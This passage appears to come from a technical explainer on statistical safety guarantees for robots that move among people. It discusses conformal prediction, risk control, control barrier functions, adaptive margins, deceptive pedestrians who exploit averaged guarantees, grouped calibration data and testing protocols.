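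Suppose someone is walking towards a door. At each step, they can go forward at a cost of 0, left or right at a cost of 1, or back at a cost of 2. If β is 3, the chance of a forward step is 91% and the chance of each sideways step is 4.5%. If β is 0, all four directions are equally likely. The robot starts with a 90% belief that β is 3 and a 10% belief that it is 0, so it expects a forward step with a probability of 84%.

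If the person then takes two steps to the left, the belief that β is 3 falls to 23%, and the expected chance of another forward step falls to 40%. The robot now has to leave room on every side of this person, but it can be less cautious around everyone else. It can make this adjustment without inferring why the person turned.

This works well for people who are indifferent or unusual, but a deceiver can defeat it by acting predictably first. Each forward step raises the probability that the robot assigns to β = 3. After ten of them, the robot does not rate β = 0 as more likely until the person's ninth step to the left. Without the ten forward steps, two steps to the left would have been enough.

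An engineer can limit this by having the robot give less weight to older observations. If the robot assumes a 5% chance at every step that the person switches between being predictable and unpredictable, two steps to the left are again enough, however long the person has walked normally. This also makes predictions slightly wider for everyone. The robot gives a normal walker's next forward step a probability of 86% instead of 91%.

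Forgetting shortens the delay but can't remove it. If each step takes half a second, a robot with forgetting needs one second to notice two unexpected steps. Moving at 3 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, it travels 4.1 metres before it stops. Without forgetting, the nine steps take 4.5 seconds and the robot travels 14.6 metres. A patient deceiver can also behave normally until the robot is close.

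The engineer therefore also needs a speed limit that doesn't depend on what the robot has inferred about people's intentions. If a person could step into its path 1 metre ahead, this robot would have to drive at about 0.9 metres per second or less to stop in time. The limit also slows the robot around honest people, but only when they are close enough for a mistake to hurt them.

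## Choosing a guarantee and testing whether it holds

A speed limit reduces the harm a robot can do when it misjudges people's intentions, but it does not prevent the mistake. RCIP limits the average rate of mistakes across encounters. Other methods limit the risk at each moment, limit the average error rate over the robot's working life, or rule out failure as long as people stay within assumed physical limits. A robot can meet one of these guarantees while violating another, so an engineer has to know which one a figure such as "99% safe" refers to.

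| Guarantee | What it limits | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over scenarios | Share of new encounters with an error | New encounters that resemble the recorded ones | The errors all fall on one group, or people change |
| Limit at each time step | Chance that the next step is unsafe | A safe starting position and a valid error margin | Small risks add up over an encounter |
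| Long-run average | Share of errors over the whole run | Feedback after each decision | The errors come all at once |
| Worst case | Any failure within the assumed limits | Correct limits on how people can move | Someone exceeds the limits, or the robot can't move |

Repeated recalibration can restore RCIP's guarantee when people react to the robot, but it remains an average over scenarios.

### Limiting the risk at each moment

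A robot can check its safety several times a second instead of once per encounter. In Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, a planner suggests a movement and a safety filter changes it as little as possible. The filter uses a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the edge of safety:

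*h* = *d*² − 1

Here *d* is the distance to the person in metres, and the safety radius is 1 metre. The filter lets *h* fall at a rate of at most *h* per second. At a distance of 2 metres, *h* is 3, so the robot and the person may approach each other at up to 0.75 metres per second. At 1.5 metres the limit is 0.42, and at 1 metre it is zero.

The approach speed also depends on what the person does next, which the robot has to predict. The filter therefore lets *h* fall by at most *h* − λ per second, where λ is a margin. A margin of 1 lowers the approach speed limit at 2 metres from 0.75 to 0.5 metres per second.

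Gonzales and colleagues choose λ by *conformal risk control*, which limits the average size of a loss instead of the frequency of misses. Their loss is the amount by which the prediction error exceeds λ. They take the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average loss in simulated encounters below 0.01, after correcting for limited data. A neural network then learns to predict a suitable margin for each situation, so the robot can act less cautiously when people are easy to predict.

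A small average loss doesn't by itself make large errors rare enough. If the average is 0.01, Markov's inequality ensures only that the loss exceeds 1 at most 1% of the time. A 99% guarantee at each step therefore needs a margin of 1 added to λ, which would halve the speed limit again, to 0.25 metres per second. The published online algorithm leaves this margin out. The paper also gives the allowed failure probability in its experiments as 0.99, although its theorem would need 0.01. An engineer who put 0.99 into the formula would get an added margin of about 0.01 and only a 1% guarantee.

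The team tested the filter in two simulations. In the first, run 100 times, a person walked towards the robot and passed it on a random side. In the second, run 100 times for each of five routes, a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians generated a crowd. The table gives the percentages of collisions, violations of the safety constraint and successful arrivals.

| Robot | One person | Several people |
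|---|---|---|
| No margin for prediction errors | 16.0 / 57.0 / 100.0 | 38.8 / 81.4 / 96.4 |
| Fixed margin | 0.0 / 1.0 / 14.0 | 10.2 / 49.0 / 31.6 |
| Margin that adapts to the situation | 2.0 / 15.0 / 78.0 | 3.0 / 53.2 / 84.8 |

The adaptive margin gave the best balance between satisfying the constraint and reaching the goal, since the robot with the fixed margin rarely arrived. But the adaptive robot still violated its constraint in about half of the crowd tests. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that it misses the 99% target because the network's margins are imperfect. They also expect it to do worse when people behave differently from the offline data. People may do so around a robot, since the pedestrian recordings contained no robots.

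Even a robot that met the target could break the constraint often. The one-person encounter lasts 80 steps of 0.1 seconds each. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance of at least one unsafe step is 55% if the steps are independent, and it could be as high as 80%. To guarantee a risk of at most 15% per encounter by limiting the risk at each step, the engineer would have to set the limit at 0.19%.

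### Adjusting the margin after each miss

All the guarantees so far depend on recordings that resemble the robot's new encounters. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop this assumption. Their method keeps a working risk level α*ₜ* and changes it after every prediction:

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*)

Here α is the risk level the user accepts, err*ₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working level, which enlarges the next prediction set. A correct prediction raises the working level slightly.

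The 19 errors from the first conformal prediction example show how this works. The accepted risk is 10%, so the initial margin is again 46 centimetres. With a step size of 0.05, each correct prediction raises the working level by 0.5 percentage points and each miss lowers it by 4.5. The list of past errors stays fixed here for simplicity, but in practice the robot would keep updating it.

| Encounter | Working level | Margin | Actual error | Result |
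|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 46 cm | 20 cm | Correct |
| 2 | 10.5% | 46 cm | 31 cm | Correct |
| 3 | 11.0% | 39 cm | 55 cm | Miss |
| 4 | 6.5% | 46 cm | 62 cm | Miss |
| 5 | 2.0% | 71 cm | 80 cm | Miss |
| 6 | −2.5% | Unlimited | Any | Correct |

In the sixth encounter, the working level is negative and the set contains every possible position. The robot can't miss, so the level rises again, but it takes five encounters to get back to zero. The guarantee follows from this. Since the level can never drift far from the range between 0 and 1, misses and correct predictions have to balance out in the long run. After *T* predictions, the share of misses differs from α by at most

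(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*)

This guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even one an opponent chooses, but it can take a long time to become useful. Gibbs and Candès use a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which gives a bound of 181/*T* at a 10% risk level. The robot could still have missed up to 28% of the time after 1,000 encounters, and up to 11.8% after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 lowers the limit after 1,000 encounters to 11.9% but makes the margin fluctuate more. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data.

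The robot also has to find out after each encounter whether its prediction was correct. It can check a predicted path by watching where the person goes, but it may never learn whether it predicted the person's intent correctly unless it asks.

#### A patient opponent

Someone who wants to harm the robot's record or its passengers can exploit the long-run average. Suppose the step size is 0.005 and this person passes the robot 200 times, walking almost exactly as predicted. The working level rises from 10% to 20%, and the margin shrinks from 46 to 34 centimetres. On the next pass, the person steps 40 centimetres to the side and the robot hits them, which the original margin would have prevented.

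The robot has now missed once in 201 encounters, or 0.5% of the time, far below the permitted 10%. Its working level falls by less than half a point, so its margin stays at 34 centimetres. The person could cause 22 collisions in a row before the margin returned to 46 centimetres, and the overall miss rate would still be 9.9%. The guarantee would still hold, because it limits only the overall miss rate, regardless of when the misses happen or how much harm they do.

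#### A crowd that changes

Prediction errors can cluster even when no one is working against the robot. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, tested adaptive prediction regions among 20 simulated people in a 12 by 12 metre area. Each region is an ellipse stretched in the direction of the predictor's largest recent errors. A version of the adaptive rule that chooses among several step sizes sets the ellipse's overall size. The team trained the robot by reinforcement learning and increased the safety penalty when the worst 5% of recent training runs became too unsafe.

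They ran 1,250 episodes in a familiar crowd and the same number in each of three unfamiliar ones. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision. GenSafeNav is an earlier system that uses adaptive circles.

| Crowd | GenSafeNav | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 2.72 | – | 2.24 |
| People crossing the robot's route | 26.80 | 25.52 | 21.36 |
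| People merging into a narrow stream | 19.92 | 15.20 | 13.28 |
| People who suddenly speed up | 30.08 | 25.12 | 24.32 |

The ellipses helped most with crossing people. When people suddenly sped up, the ellipses reduced collisions by only 0.8 points, which is less than the variation between the five batches of 250 test episodes. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar crowds is much larger than the difference between methods. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because the crossing people walked at about 1.8 metres per second and the robot was designed for a top speed of about 1 metre per second.

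The regions also missed their 90% target. With ellipses, average coverage in the crossing and merging crowds ranged from 79% to 88%. In the crossing crowd, the circles covered 88% of people's next positions at time step 10 and 91% at step 80, but only 52% at step 40, when the robot was among the crowd. An average over the whole run partly hides this drop. The ellipses covered 74% at step 40.

Li and colleagues cap the radius of the regions at 1 metre so that the robot can still navigate. They acknowledge that this removes the nominal guarantee, which relies on regions that can grow without limit after repeated misses. They also demonstrated the system on a physical robot but did not report collision rates for those runs.

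### Calibrating decisions instead of predictions

A prediction error matters only if it affects what the robot does. When a robot calibrates its predictions, a mistake about someone on the far side of a square can enlarge every region and block its way. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore apply the adaptive rule directly to the robot's decisions:

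λ*ₜ*₊₁ = λ*ₜ* + η(ε − ℓ*ₜ*)

The setting λ determines how bold the robot is, η is the step size, ε is the accepted average loss, and ℓ*ₜ* is a score from 0 to 1 for how badly the last decision turned out. The robot becomes more cautious after a bad result and bolder after a good one.

The average loss after *t* steps is at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + *K*) / *t*

This requires the robot's decisions to be *eventually safe*, which means that if the robot stays at or below some setting, λ_safe, for *K* steps, its average loss over those steps is no more than ε, whatever people do. If the robot starts 1 unit above that setting, with a step size of 0.1 and *K* = 20, the bound comes within one percentage point of ε after 3,000 steps. A safe setting always exists for prediction sets, because the set can include everything, but Lekeufack and colleagues note that one may not exist for decisions. If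 people sometimes walk into a stationary robot, even standing still may not keep the loss low enough.

In a test of the method on a recording of a busy campus crossing, the robot was supposed to keep an average distance of at least 2 metres from the nearest person. It avoided collisions at three of four step sizes and crossed in 16 to 17 seconds. A robot that used adaptive prediction regions took 25 to 27 seconds and had a collision at each of its three step sizes.

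The choice of loss matters more here than the comparison. A third robot, which ignored people, kept an average distance of 4.1 metres, twice the target, yet at one point it came within 16 centimetres of someone and collided. An engineer therefore can't use average distance to distinguish a safe robot from a dangerous one, and should instead use a loss that is high only when something bad happens, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Even then, a patient opponent can exploit the fact that the loss is averaged. The test also used only one scene, and its pedestrians were recorded, so they couldn't react to the robot.

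*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) combines this rule with safety filters for several agents. Gonzales and colleagues object that the rule limits only the average violation over time, while robots near people need a limit at each step. Their objection is sound for collisions, but weaker for delays or unnecessary questions, where users care about something close to the average.

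### Allowing for everything a person could do

In *reachability analysis*, the engineer assumes physical limits, such as a top speed, and calculates every position a person could reach, without using a probability distribution. The robot then chooses a movement that is safe for all those positions. The Deception Game gives a guarantee of this kind, although it leaves out actions the robot considers very unlikely.

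Without such a restriction, the reachable area grows quickly. Someone who can move at 2 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 6 metres after three seconds. If they start in the middle of the hallway arena and the walls don't block them, this area covers about two thirds of the arena. For this reason, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider safety against all permissible trajectories overly conservative.

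An engineer can keep a guarantee strong by narrowing what it covers. For example, it might cover only that the robot is stationary by the time anyone could touch it. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second squared, the robot needs half a second and half a metre to stop. In that time a person moving at an assumed maximum of 2 metres per second could come 1 metre closer. The robot therefore has to start braking when someone is 1.5 metres away, plus whatever distance both cover during its reaction time. This guarantee holds equally well for cooperative, obstructing and deceptive people, and fails only if someone moves faster than assumed or the brakes don't work. It doesn't help the robot choose the right hallway or find out where a carrot belongs.

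The guarantees cover different kinds of failure, so an engineer can combine several. A worst-case limit suits high-speed collisions, while an average over scenarios suits misread intentions. Adaptive margins can correct slow drift between calibrations, as long as the worst-case limit still applies when the margins shrink.

### People hidden by the average

An average failure rate can hide failures around non-cooperative people, just as it can hide failures around wheelchair users whose movements the predictor always gets wrong. Suppose 1% of a robot's encounters involve a non-cooperative person and the robot fails in all of them. It can still keep its average failure rate within a 15% limit if it fails in no more than 14.1% of its other encounters. Only about 4 of 400 calibration scenarios would involve a non-cooperative person, so failing in all of them would hardly affect the calibration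 result.

To certify the group separately, the engineer needs recordings of it. At a risk level of 15%, RCIP's p-value is 0.85*ⁿ* if the robot makes no errors in *n* such encounters. With a δ of 0.01, the smallest *n* that passes is 29. Since only 1% of encounters are of this kind, the engineer would need about 2,900 ordinary scenarios to collect 29 of them on average, and over 3,800 to be 95% sure of having enough.

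Twenty-nine encounters are also enough only if the robot makes no errors. A robot that fails in 5% of these encounters has a 23% chance of completing 29 without an error. If it makes one error, the engineer needs at least 42 encounters, even with the direct binomial calculation.

Recruiting people to obstruct the robot is much quicker than waiting for someone to obstruct it unprompted. But the certificate then covers the behaviour that the recruits chose or the engineer requested, and real obstructors may behave differently. It also provides little evidence about how the robot would handle someone who studies it first to find a weakness.

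The engineer can test one shared threshold on every group and accept it only if the largest p-value is at most δ, as RCIP does for errors and questions. The chance of accepting a threshold that breaks the limit for any group is then at most δ. A separate threshold for each group could reduce the number of questions, but the robot would have to know which group it was facing, and a deceptive person will try to look cooperative.

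### Repeated recordings of the same people

Suppose the 400 calibration scenarios are 20 recordings each of 20 colleagues, so they aren't independent.

Survey statisticians usually correct for this by dividing the number of recordings by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of recordings per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With 20 recordings each and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, which leaves about 138 effective scenarios. At a 15% risk level, the Hoeffding term allows errors in 9 of 138 scenarios. This is equivalent to 26 errors in 400, compared with 39 if the recordings were independent.

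More recordings of the same colleagues would help very little, because at this correlation 20 people can never provide more than 200 effective scenarios. The formula is also only a rule of thumb. It corrects the variance of an average, so it doesn't prove that RCIP's p-value is valid, and 20 people are too few to estimate the correlation well.

Conformal methods for grouped data offer a proper guarantee, although a different one. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, assume that the groups are exchangeable and that the observations within each group are too. For a robot, each person is a group. Each recorded person gets the same total weight, divided equally among their recordings. The new person also gets that weight, and the method treats their unknown error as infinite.

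With 20 people, each has a weight of 1/21. To cover 85% of the total, including the unknown part, the threshold has to cover 89.25% of the weighted errors in the recordings. With five people, the unknown part is 1/6, or 16.7%. That is more than the accepted risk of 15%, so the prediction set has to include everything, even with thousands of recordings. This guarantee has no separate δ, so an unlucky choice of 20 people can still produce a much higher error rate.

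Lee and colleagues predict the first observation of someone new, but a household or office robot meets the same people again and could learn from earlier encounters. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) includes a method that combines one person's observations with information from other people. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the robot has only a few observations of the person. Its method uses about half of those observations to adapt the predictor to that person and the rest to help calibrate it.

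The proof assumes that the number of recordings a person provides is unrelated to how they behave. Volunteers who enjoy working with the robot may come back more often, which would break this assumption. Both methods also assume that the order of a person's encounters doesn't matter, so neither covers people who behave differently as they get used to the robot.

### Testing the robot

A final test should use people who appear in neither the training data nor the calibration set. If the engineer splits 400 recordings of 20 colleagues at random, almost every colleague will appear in both the test set and the data used to build the system, and the test will measure only how well the robot works with those 20. The engineer should fix the threshold, the planner and the definitions of "success" and "help" before the test begins. Anyone who changes a setting after seeing the results needs new people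 for the next test.

The results should be broken down by group size and by type of behaviour, including ignoring, competing with, obstructing and misleading the robot. Each failure rate should appear with the number of encounters it is based on. If a robot has no failures in 29 encounters, its true failure rate could still be almost 15% at 99% confidence. The upper limit falls to 4.5% after 100 encounters without a failure, and to 1% after 459.

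#### Simulated and real people

Simulated people are useful for encounters that are rare or too dangerous to stage. An engineer can train a simulated opponent against the finished planner and let it behave well for hundreds of encounters before it attacks. But simulations don't show how often real people answer a question, whether they answer truthfully or how their behaviour changes over several weeks.

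It therefore makes sense to run the same ordinary encounters with both simulated and real people. If the robot misses 4% of the time with simulated people but 12% with real ones, the engineer should also distrust the simulated results for dangerous encounters, which nobody can check directly. Recruited participants can also try to obstruct or mislead a slow, padded robot. They should get several attempts after learning how it works, because most people don't know its weaknesses on their first attempt.

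#### Watching for rising miscoverage

Once the robot is in use, a running score can show whether its predictions have begun to miss more often. The score starts at 1. Each miss doubles it, and each correct prediction multiplies it by about 0.82 (0.70/0.85). Both factors come from comparing a miss rate of 30% with the accepted rate of 15%. The robot resets the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, and raises an alarm if it reaches 1,000.

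If the miss rate rises to 30%, the alarm comes after about 95 encounters. If the rate stays at or below 15% regardless of what happened in earlier encounters, false alarms occur on average no more than once in 1,000 encounters. Without the reset, a long period without problems would push the score so low that a later rise in the miss rate would go unnoticed for hundreds of encounters. A separate score for each group size or location can reveal a problem that the overall score does not show.

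To update this score, the robot needs to know which hallway each person meant to take. Encounters in which it asked a question aren't enough, because it asks when it is unsure and might miss more often when it is confident. It could also ask a random 5% of people afterwards. At that rate, 95 checks would take about 1,900 encounters, so the engineer may want to check more often in the first weeks. After an alarm, the robot should return to a cautious setting until the engineer has recalibrated it.

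#### When stopping isn't safe

Many planners stop the robot when they can't find a safe path. In the campus test by Lekeufack and colleagues, pedestrians sometimes ran into a robot that had stopped because its prediction regions blocked every route. Those pedestrians were recorded, and real people would probably walk around the robot more often. But a stationary robot can still block a fire exit, and a car that stops at a junction may be hit from behind.

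The planner should therefore start a movement only if it already has a plan for reaching a place where the robot can wait without blocking anyone. It should keep this escape plan until it finds another. In the hallway test, the robot car would enter a hallway only if it could also back out, and it would wait beside the entrance instead of in front of it. If someone then followed it in, it would go further only after confirming that it could leave at the other end.

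Tests should trigger the fallback at random moments, including when people are on both sides of the robot, because the fallback may otherwise run too rarely to reveal a fault. An encounter counts as a failure if the robot hits or traps someone while using the fallback, even if every prediction was correct.
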